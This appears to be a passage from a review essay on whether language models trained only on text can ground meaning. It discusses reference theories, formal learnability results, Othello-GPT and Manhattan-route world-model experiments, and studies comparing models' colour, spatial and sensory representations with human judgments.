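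Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* defends inherited reference. It draws on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, including the word's history. A model receives only strings of text, but those strings have histories that lead back to things in the world, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer. On this view, O's word "coconut" could be about coconuts because he got it from people who used it for coconuts, even though he couldn't recognise one. Bender and Koller's example of picking out the object would then test transfer rather than reference. But something about how a system uses words must matter too, because a photocopier also reproduces words with the right history, and hardly anyone thinks that it refers to anything.

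Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding (sensorimotor, communicative, epistemic, relational and referential) and regard the referential kind as central to the puzzle about vectors. For a state to refer to a thing, they require it to have the function of carrying information about that thing, which excludes the photocopier. O is a harder case because, as he listened to the cable, he was rewarded only for predicting B. But if he could predict B's remarks about catapults only by tracking how catapults work, selection for good predictions would also have selected for states that track catapults. According to Floridi and colleagues' summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that pretraining alone might produce reference in this way in limited domains, where researchers have found internal states that track the world.

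### Circumvented or solved

Floridi and colleagues argued in December 2025 that language models get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it. Their argument uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems as objects connected by arrows. They represent two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. The person can take the human route, which is to consult written sources and interpret them, or can prompt a model and interpret its output.

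They call the model's answer sound if every claim in it also appears on the human route, which they write as P_AI ⊆ P_human. If the question is what photosynthesis mainly requires, the human route gives light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" is then sound but incomplete, while an answer that includes soil is unsound. A refusal is always sound because it makes no claims.

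Another arrow, representing experience, runs directly from the person to the world. The model's route has no such arrow. It begins with text by people who have already connected their words to things and ends with a person who has to interpret the output. Floridi and colleagues therefore conclude that a model only inherits grounding. They think it will inevitably make things up sometimes, since it can't check a plausible sentence against the world.

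The mathematics doesn't establish this conclusion. The two propositions they prove are about when an answer is sound and when it amounts to knowledge. The missing arrow in their diagram is an assumption, which they defend in ordinary prose, so the argument about grounding would be just as strong without the category theory. They also judge soundness by human sources instead of truth. When the customer-service chatbot of Klarna, a payments company, correctly explains how to write some Python code, they count the answer as a failure because the company's documents don't cover programming.

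In the prose argument, they write that a partial solution would need a system with its own causal connections to the world, perhaps through a camera or a robot's body. They deny that current cameras and robots provide this, because such systems process digital representations of sensor data and lack human experience. But a human brain also processes signals from the eye. If the difference is conscious experience, the argument, like Searle's, applies equally to robots. If causal connection is what matters, Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that their conditions don't require the information to reach the system directly.

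### What a learner can recover from assertions

Several mathematical results, unlike these arguments, measure how much information about meaning a body of text contains, for simplified languages. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from the unit tests in the Java example. Programmers are more likely to assert that x equals 3 when it does, so code contains many true statements that two expressions have the same value.

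They idealised this as an oracle that correctly answers any question of the form "do these two expressions have the same value in this context?" The learner can query the oracle any number of times, provided that it eventually stops, and must turn each expression into a representation. A second program, which can't query the oracle, then has to determine from two representations and a context whether the expressions have the same value in that context.

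The learner succeeds if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. In simple arithmetic, for example, "2+2" is always 4. The learner goes through every possible string of symbols in a fixed order, shortest first, asks the oracle whether each one equals the given expression, and stores the position of the first match. If the list begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, then "2+2" and "1+3" both match at the fifth entry, so the learner stores 5 for both without needing to know what four is. However, the method is too slow to be practical. With ten digits and a plus sign, the learner would ask more than 20 billion questions about 9876543210, because no earlier string in the list matches it.

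Variables break strong transparency, because x can be 2 in one program and 7 in another. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of short programs for which the learner has to fail. The programs contain an unknown number M and a function, leq(), that returns whether some number n is less than M. The learner must work out when leq() has the same value as "True". If it asks about programs where n is 10, 100 and 1,000, and the oracle answers yes each time, M could still be 1,001 or infinite. In a program where n is 5,000, leq() is false if M is 1,001 and true if M is infinite. The same ambiguity remains above the largest number the learner asks about, so no learner that stops after finitely many questions can get every case right.

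This standard is demanding because the learner must make no mistakes across infinitely many contexts. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range. Twenty questions are enough for numbers below a million. The proof doesn't depend on the learner's lack of eyes or hands. A person who could run only finitely many of the programs and watch the screen would be stuck in the same way, unless someone revealed M. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result there because words like "it" also change what they refer to.

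### Reading entailment from probabilities

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, got a more favourable result by making assumptions about the people who write the text. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat". They asked whether such entailments could be worked out from an ideal language model, one whose probabilities exactly match the texts that people produce.

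They began with writers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose that John is equally likely to have no cats, one or two. At each step the writer can write A, write B or stop, and picks with equal probability among whichever of these is honest. Stopping is always honest. With one cat, for instance, the writer chooses between B and stopping, so half the texts begin with B, and half of those continue with B again. On average, 108 texts would begin as follows:

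| John's cats | Texts | A, A | A, B | B, B | B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Two | 36 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 108 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 4 |

Merrill and colleagues prove that, with such writers, A entails B exactly when a text is as likely to begin "A, B" as "A, A". Both totals are 4, so A entails B. Texts begin "B, A" 4 times and "B, B" 13 times, so B doesn't entail A. Someone who had only the bottom row and didn't know what a cat is could work out both facts.

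The bottom row would be the same if the sentences were about Mary's boats. The proof shows that text can reveal relations among sentences, the kind of meaning conceptual-role theorists care about. It doesn't show that text can reveal which things the sentences are about. Given perfect probabilities, O could work out that having two coconuts implies having one, but still be unable to find a coconut.

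Real writers don't pick true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore also consider what they call Gricean speakers, who weigh how much a text would tell a listener against the effort of producing it. In situation w, the probability of a text z is proportional to exp(α·I(z; w) − c(z)). Here c is the cost of the text and α is how much the speaker cares about being informative. I is the information that the text gives the listener, measured by how much it raises the logarithm of the probability the listener assigns to w. For these speakers, A entails B exactly when

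p(A, B) / p(A, end) = p(B, B) / p(B, end),

where "end" means that the text stops. Repeating B tells the listener nothing, so the right-hand side depends only on how costly B is compared with stopping. If writers stop after B 50 times as often as they repeat it, the ratio is 1/50. When A entails B, adding B after A is equally pointless, so the ratio on the left is also 1/50.

The ratios can also match by coincidence. Suppose that B is "The coin landed heads" and A gives no information about the toss. Half the time B is false, and honest writers never add it. When B is true, it is informative, and they might add it twice as often as a pointless remark. The average is again 1/50, though A doesn't entail B. The theorem excludes such cases by putting a strict condition on what counts as information to the listener, and real listeners may not meet that condition.

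Estimating these probabilities by counting would also take an enormous amount of text. Merrill and colleagues calculate that sentences of four words would require about 10^10 training sentences, roughly the amount GPT-3 learned from. Each extra word multiplies this by about 21, so ten-word sentences would require about 10^17, or ten million such corpora. A language model can do better than counting because it generalises to sentences it has never seen. But the test relies on the probability that a writer repeats a sentence word for word, which happens so rarely that training barely penalises a model for getting that probability wrong. The test worked to some extent on simulated Gricean text in a toy language with seven utterances, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that it would work on the neural models of the time.

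They also proved a more general theorem, which doesn't assume Gricean speakers. Text probabilities determine a semantic relation, such as entailment, as long as any two languages that differ in that relation also differ in the probability of at least one text. The theorem depends mostly on this condition, which is close to assuming that the information is in the text. The proof gives no method for extracting the relation and doesn't guarantee that a computer could do it.

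Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried a similar test on real language models and natural sentences. The test detected entailment well above chance, though not perfectly, across many datasets and models. But it worked in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. The researchers attribute this reversal to redundancy. The theory assumes writers never state what readers already know, whereas real writers repeat themselves and spell out conclusions, as in "All the shops were shut, so the bakery was shut."

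This is good evidence that models trained to predict text learn something about which sentences entail which, and it counts against the 2022 explanation of how that information gets into the text. The researchers could tell whether high or low scores indicated entailment because their datasets already recorded which sentences entail which. If O had the same probabilities but no such record, he would need a correct theory of how people write before he could use the probabilities.

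## A model trained only on records of Othello games

The proofs in the previous section concern how much information text contains, not how much of it a neural network will learn. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this with the board game Othello. They trained a network on lists of moves and never showed it a board, so it was in much the same position as the octopus on the cable. Since they could compute the true board after every move, they could check whether the network's activations encoded it.

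Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A single disc can change colour many times, so working out the legal moves from a list of earlier ones takes a lot of bookkeeping.

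### Training on move lists

Othello-GPT is a small version of the kind of network used for language models. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The vectors for these tokens started out random, so the model had no information that C4 is next to B4 or that the squares form a grid. Its only task was to predict the next move in a game.

Li and colleagues trained one model on 20 million synthetic games, in which a program chose legal moves at random, and another on about 110,000 games from expert tournaments. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the model trained on synthetic games, 5.17% for the model trained on tournament games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

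The synthetic model could not have done this by memorising games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another model on 20 million games that began with only three of them. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but the model's error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each square to predict from the activations whether the square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes that were small neural networks were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on a network with random parameters.

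This is only moderately good evidence that the model tracks the board, because the activations contain information about the moves, and a powerful probe might be partly working out the board from the moves itself. The comparison with the random network makes this less likely.

To find out whether the model used the board, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour. They then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the edited board. Suppose Black opens at C5 (row C, column 5), which turns the disc at D5 black. White can now play C4, C6 or E6. If D5 were still white, White could play B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5, but not C6. If the model uses the board, editing D5 back to white should make it stop predicting C6 and start predicting B5, D3 and F5.

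The researchers counted an error for each illegal move among the top predictions and each legal move missing from them. Judged against the edited board, the predictions for 1,000 positions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. In another 1,000 cases, as in the D5 example, no legal game could have produced the edited board, because every move must flip at least one disc. In these cases, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

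These edits are stronger evidence than the probe because they show that changing the board inside the model changes its predictions as the rules require. The results for impossible boards are especially convincing because those positions never occurred in training, so the model can't have learned which moves usually follow them.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The rules are the same for both players, so a model that predicts legal moves can treat each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, whatever its colour. When they labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% when the discs were labelled black and white. A linear probe can do little computation of its own, so this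 result also makes it harder to argue that the probe, rather than the model, worked out the state of the board.

Nanda and colleagues could then edit the model's representation of the board just by adding a vector to the activations. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and removing one reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method and found that the models had learned similar features of it.

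### One board or many local rules

From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves at an earlier layer of the model than the correct board, so the model doesn't always work out the board before the legal moves. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough at this stage, because fewer squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move. But edits to the model's representation of the board still changed its late-game predictions as expected, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

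Other researchers have described Othello-GPT as a bag of heuristics, meaning a large collection of rules that work most of the time. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, gives the example of a rule that B4 is empty unless a player took it before A4. This rule fails in any game where someone plays A4 first and B4 later.

A large set of local rules could still add up to an accurate board. One test is whether the model allows the same continuations after two different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran this test on the two models from the original experiment. The synthetic model scored 98% and the championship model 0%. When they replaced 10% of the moves during play with other legal moves chosen at random,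 the synthetic model still completed legal games 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the championship model.

A different test gave a worse result. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) briefly trained models on new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A model that relies on the board should give the same answer for any two move lists that lead to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, no better than one that had not been trained on any games, which scored 0.71. When the researchers trained models to output the whole board, the models often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on the predicted board often matched those on the real one.

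These results are compatible. Training rewards the model only for predicting moves, so it has to track only as much of the board as those predictions require. The synthetic model's board is accurate enough to keep a game legal, and the edits show that the model uses it. This doesn't mean the model will rely on the board when someone trains it to do something else.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

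For the main example in their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, along with pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi records. They generated routes between intersections and wrote each one as a start, a destination and a list of directions such as north or southwest. They then trained models from scratch to predict the next direction. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and another from random walks.

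The models' next turns were legal almost 100% of the time, and the shortest-route model found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. Vafa and colleagues use an example to show that legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

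They therefore used the same tests as for Othello, with random legal turns as the detours. The last four columns show how often the model produced a valid route:

| Training routes | Same place, same continuations | No detours | Detours at 1% of turns | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

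The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. When a route included an impossible turn, they added a street that would allow it. Even the random-walk model produced a map full of streets that ran in the wrong direction or crossed over others. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate gave a map much closer to the real one. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model was far from recovering the street map.

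Their control rules out scattered random errors, but a model could also have an accurate map and sometimes misrepresent its position on it. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found that the random-walk model did this. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. In an experiment similar to the Othello edits, they changed the activations to represent a different intersection near the destination. The model then chose the correct turn for the new location in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they substituted a random intersection. The activations also contained information about which streets connected which intersections.

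Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the illegal turns to overlap between the vectors for different intersections. The signal for the current position weakened when a route was long and its destination still far away, a situation that was rare in training but often resulted from detours. Signals for other intersections could then interfere. When the researchers kept adding the correct position to the activations, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, though many detour failures remained.

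The same defence doesn't apply to the models trained on purposeful routes. A probe could predict the next intersection from the current position and a turn 89% of the time for the random-walk model, but only 24% for the shortest-route model and 12% for the traffic model. In both Othello and Manhattan, random data therefore led to a better internal map than data produced by someone pursuing a goal. The random datasets were also much larger, which may explain part of the difference. But the traffic model learned from about ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model and its map was no better, so variety seems to matter too.

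This is a problem for language-only training because people mostly write about what is useful or surprising to a reader, much as a taxi driver mostly takes sensible routes. Even a very large corpus might give a model few examples of things that people rarely have a reason to describe.

### Planets and the law of gravity

The 2025 study's main experiment concerned a law of physics. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in them (an R² above 0.9999).

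Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the model further to predict this force, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They repeated this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

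The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a planet's mass barely affects its orbit when its sun is far heavier. The orbits therefore contained very little information about planetary mass, which is one of the quantities in the formula. But they contained plenty about distance, so the lack of information about mass can't be the whole explanation.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, identified another cause. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens whose vectors started out unrelated, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and did so poorly. Liu and colleagues gave new models the coordinates as numbers instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up.

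They also found that the number of past positions a model received affected what it learned. With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit from the activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the force was almost perfectly readable (0.999) and the ellipse less so. This makes sense, because for a short interval Δt the next position is approximately

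r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The term a(t) is its acceleration towards the sun, which is proportional to the force divided by its mass. A model given two positions has to work out this acceleration, whereas a model given many can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

The models with more positions also made better predictions, so accurate prediction alone doesn't lead a network to Newton's law. Planets do move in ellipses, so a model that has learned the ellipse has learned something true about the orbit, but it lacks the more general description that would help with new problems. Liu and colleagues relied on probes and didn't edit the models' representations of forces or ellipses, so their evidence that the models use these quantities is weaker than the evidence from Othello.

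### Spiegel's objection

Spiegel argues that the Othello result can't support conclusions about the physical world, because Othello is already a game of symbols. People can play it with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor or drive a car that way. A list of moves also determines the whole board, while there is no reason to think that verbal descriptions determine a complete picture of the world.

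He suspects that language models rely on elaborate rules about words. For instance, a person knows that a fridge can't be in an apple because fridges are bigger. A model could instead learn that "is in the fridge" can follow "the apple", but "is in the apple" can't follow "the fridge". With enough text, it could learn a separate rule for every such pair without ever representing size.

The best reply is that a network can fail to learn information its data contain. Li and colleagues chose a game whose move records determine the board position so that they could test whether a network would learn it. Success wasn't guaranteed, since the orbit model gave absurd answers about force even though the planets' positions determine their accelerations. The Othello result is therefore good evidence against the general claim that training on sequences can produce only rules about which symbols follow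 which. Researchers can use the same method to test whether a model handles fridges and apples by such rules, by looking for an internal measure of size and editing it.

The random-walk taxi model also weakens the point about pen and paper, since Manhattan is a physical place and the model recovered much of its layout from the names of turns. But programs generated both the turns, from an accurate map, and the synthetic Othello games, from the rules. People make mistakes and leave most things out when they write, so Spiegel is right that neither experiment shows how much of the world a model can recover from ordinary text.

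Even complete game records may not be the easiest data to learn from. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained a model on both the moves and pictures of the board. It predicted moves better than models trained on only one of the two, and its internal representations were less sensitive to irrelevant changes. The moves already determine the board, so the pictures must have made the same information easier to learn. That alone might lead a developer who cares about competitiveness to include them.

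Of the three senses of grounding, Othello-GPT supports structural correspondence. It meets Williams's demanding version, because changing the correspondence changes which moves the model gets right. The case for reference is much weaker. A program generated the games, so the model's states had no particular board to refer to. The move lists also don't determine which corner of a real board is A1, because every legal game stays legal after rotating the board 180 degrees and renaming the squares to match.

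These experiments also did not test transfer to perception and action. Someone who connected Othello-GPT to a camera would first have to train it to match parts of the image to squares on the board. Its internal board might make this quick to learn, since a few matched squares would fix the positions of all the others.

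## What text-trained models represent of colour, space and the senses

A complete list of the moves in an Othello game determines the state of the board, but ordinary writing may not determine how colours look or where cities are. People who write about oranges, for example, rarely mention that orange lies between red and yellow. To find out how much of this information text contains, researchers have compared language models with maps and with measurements of human perception. Most of these studies look for structural correspondence, which means they test whether things that look alike, sound alike or lie near each other also have similar representations in the model.

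### Colour

CIELAB gives every colour three coordinates: how light it is, where it falls between red and green, and where it falls between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours in this space corresponds to how different they look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared CIELAB with the vectors that BERT and two similar text-trained models had for colour words. They took the 18 most common names from a dataset in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples, and placed each name in CIELAB at the average position of the samples people had given that name.

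BERT's vectors contain far more than three numbers, so their coordinates can't be compared directly with CIELAB's. Abdou and colleagues compared similarities instead, a method called representational similarity analysis. For each space, they made an 18 × 18 table of how similar each colour is to every other, and checked whether the two tables rank the similarities in the same order. If red is closer to orange than to green in CIELAB, and BERT's vector for "red" is also closer to "orange" than to "green", the tables agree on that comparison. Kendall's τ is the share of comparisons on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance.

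BERT's best layer scored 0.26 when the colour words appeared in ordinary web sentences, which means agreement on about 63% of comparisons. The correlation was no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours, so the match is real but rough. Much of it also comes from simple statistics, since an older type of word vector scored 0.23 and counts of which words appear near each other scored up to 0.17.

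In a second test, Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear regression from the models' vectors to CIELAB coordinates. It explained up to 78 percentage points more of the variance than the same regression on shuffled colours. This result is less impressive than it looks, because they represented each of the 330 samples by averaging the vectors of the words people had used for it. Samples with similar names therefore got similar vectors, whatever the vectors for the words were. Even random word vectors might have done well on this test, which would explain why simple word counts came within a few points of BERT.

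The models' representations of colour words matched human perception less closely when the words often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death". Words that describe a wide variety of things matched it better, much as varied taxi routes gave a better map of Manhattan than purposeful ones. Plain statements such as "the banana is yellow" gave no detectable advantage, although they might seem the best source of information about the world. Warm colours also matched better than cool ones. Gibson and colleagues found in 2017 that people communicate more efficiently about warm colours, which they attributed to warm colours more often belonging to objects that matter to people and cool colours more often forming the background. Abdou and colleagues conjecture that this bias carries over into the statistics of written text, and so into the models.

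These tests only show what a researcher can find in a model's vectors. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether models could apply what they had learned to a new format. In their colour experiment, as described in *Representation in large language models* (2025), they showed a model a few colour names with their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light on a scale from 0 to 255. Orange, for example, is (255, 165, 0). All the examples came from one part of the spectrum, and the model had to name colours from another part.

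A model might succeed by remembering the codes, since they are common on web pages. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated the colour space, which changes every code but keeps the distances between colours the same. One such rotation moves each of the three numbers one place to the right, so that orange becomes (0, 255, 165), normally a shade of green. Memorised codes would not help with this task, but a model that had learned how colours relate to each other could use the examples to work out the new orientation and then place the remaining colours. The correct name was among the model's top three answers 36% of the time with both the real and the rotated codes.

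That is far from reliable, but it is hard to explain by memorisation. It also bears on the worry that relations alone can't determine which way is east and which is west in a description of a town. The rotated test suggests that a few labelled examples can resolve this kind of ambiguity for a model that already has the relations. However, the examples were still text, and nobody had yet connected the model to a camera.

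### Maps and dates

Patel and Pavlick ran the same kind of test on directions, using small grids. If the examples label the right-hand side of the grid "north", a model that represents how compass directions relate should label the bottom "east". Coelho Mollo and Millière report that GPT-3, the largest model in the study, could generalise to rotated grids, while smaller models failed to generalise even to new unrotated grids.

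Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama-2, a family of text-trained models with up to 70 billion parameters, represents the locations of real places and the dates of real people, works and events. They gave the models tens of thousands of names and headlines, including "Caspian Sea", "Cleopatra" and "Stephen King's It", and recorded the activations. From these, they trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude, each person's year of death, each work's release date and each headline's publication date.

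The probes for the largest model, tested on names left out of the fitting, explained 91% of the variance in position for places around the world and 86% for places in the United States. For New York City, they explained 36%; that dataset consisted of schools, churches and similar places that few people write about. Probes also recovered dates, explaining 84% of the variance for historical figures, 89% for songs, films and books, and 75% for news headlines. Larger models did better on every dataset, and using small neural networks as probes hardly improved on linear ones.

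Even 91% doesn't prove that the model has a map. The model might encode only which country each place is in, while the probe learns from its training examples where the countries are. Every French town would then land in the middle of France, which would still give a high score. Gurnee and Tegmark checked this by leaving a whole country out of the probe's training data, then testing it on that country's towns. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, still much better than chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. For New York's boroughs, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, so little of a street-level map remained. Leaving out a century of historical figures made almost no difference.

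The researchers take this as weak evidence that the model itself represents the layout, and point out that a hierarchy of regional labels could produce the same pattern. The evidence for dates is stronger, because Gurnee and Tegmark changed the activations as well as reading them. They found a neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activation tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed that activation at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous work appeared. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a newer probe, fitted to the same kinds of places and works, that can also steer the model's behaviour.

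Some of this knowledge probably required little inference from descriptions. Wikipedia gives the coordinates of many places and the release date of almost every well-known film, so people had already turned the information into numbers. This matters little for whether training on text is useful, but it limits what the result shows about recovering the world from ordinary prose. Older studies that used only co-occurrence statistics found weaker correlations, and only for a few hundred well-known cities. One of these studies, which Gurnee and Tegmark cite, found the spatial structure of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. A model can evidently represent the layout of a fictional place fairly well, which is one reason to distinguish structural correspondence from reference.

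### Sounds and tastes

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of stimuli were on a scale from 0 to 1, after showing them three examples of human ratings. They averaged ten answers for each pair and correlated the averages with human judgments. The six modalities cover three senses, since four of them (pitch, loudness, consonants and the sound of musical instruments) belong to hearing and the other two are colour and taste.

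The models' best correlations with human data were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for instruments. The result for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human data correlated with each other at only 0.46, compared with 0.90 for pitch. The human data for consonants and pitch were new, so the models could not have memorised them.

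The three domains with the highest correlations are also those in which a number can specify the stimulus: a frequency, a decibel level or a colour code. Simple arithmetic may explain much of the loudness result, since the eight tones differed only in volume, and tones with similar decibel values are easy to confuse. The pitch result requires more than arithmetic, because Western listeners find two notes an octave apart more alike than notes slightly closer together, and the models' ratings showed the same peak at 12 semitones. When asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 mentioned octaves and harmonic ratios. The models may therefore have learned this pattern from music theory, which records what people found by studying their own hearing.

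Marjieh and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the same colour codes to name in English and in Russian, which has separate basic words for light blue (*goluboy*) and darker blue (*siniy*). GPT-4 divided the colours differently in the two languages, roughly as their speakers do. One would expect this from a system that learned about colour from how people talk. It also made mistakes that few people would make, choosing "turquoise" as the main name for 46 of 330 colours when English speakers chose it for 15.

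### Where agreement with people falls

A larger test covers thousands of ordinary words. Psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales such as how pleasant the thing is, how easy it is to imagine, how much they experience it by smell, and how much they use their legs for it. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, trained on text, and GPT-4, trained on text and images, for 4,442 words. They compared the answers with average human ratings using rank correlations. These are the figures from their preprint:

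| What people and models rated | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median of 7 scales) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median of 11 scales) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Action with foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Both models scored above 0.90 on pleasantness. The published version (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) added Google's PaLM, trained on text, and Gemini, trained on text and images. According to Ciaccio and Rinaldi's summary in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (2025), the models agreed with people most on scales that don't involve the senses or movement, less on sensory scales and least on motor ones. This is the main limit found in these experiments, and it fits Hubinger's concession that training on language would not teach fine motor control.

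It is less clear that adding images caused the improvement. In the preprint, GPT-4 tended to improve more over GPT-3.5 on scales more closely related to vision, with a correlation of 0.77 across the 18 scales. Ciaccio and Rinaldi report that in the published version, the models trained on images also did better on vision-related scales. But these models differ from the text-only ones in many ways that their developers have not disclosed. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved no more on colour than on pitch or taste, and attributed its gains to better training on text. Abdou and colleagues had earlier tested two small models trained on pictures or video as well as text, and saw no major difference in how they represented colour words. A convincing test would compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images.

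Low agreement also doesn't prove that the information is missing from text. Someone could know a lot about cheese but be bad at guessing how other people would rate its smell from 0 to 5. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study by Wu, Conde and colleagues in which models improved substantially after further training on some of the human ratings. If the improvement extended to words outside that training, the models must already have contained relevant information about those words, and the training made them better at turning it into ratings. Larger models also came closer to human sensory ratings than smaller ones in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), but the ratings from every model still differed from people's more than people's differed from each other's.

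The most recent study, *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used different words and scales from Xu and colleagues, so it is not a direct replication. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, touch, movement, emotion and morality. Averaged over the scales, the best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better.

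In another experiment, the researchers gave the models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or situations that each brought to mind. They sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and word association. Then they checked whether models and people used each category for the same words. The best correlation was 0.37, while the estimate for two groups of people was 0.97, and larger models did no better. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. A second set of words and categories produced a similar gap.

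Models that can rate a word's emotional content almost as people do rarely mention emotions when listing associations with it. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do. Another possible reason is that developers train these systems to give informative answers. A person trying to be informative might also list synonyms before feelings. The leading models in the study also accept images, so a lack of pictures can't be the whole explanation. For a developer who wants a system to do research, it matters more whether the system can use the knowledge when a task requires it than whether the system mentions it unprompted.

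### People born blind

People born blind are the closest human case to a learner who knows about colour only from language. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green, and that colours form a circle. They can also reason about why things have the colours they do. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* notes that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than about those of other manufactured objects.

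Inferring a fact about colour is different from learning it from talk. Someone who knows what a stop sign is for can infer that all the stop signs in a town are the same colour, but somebody has to tell her that the colour is red.

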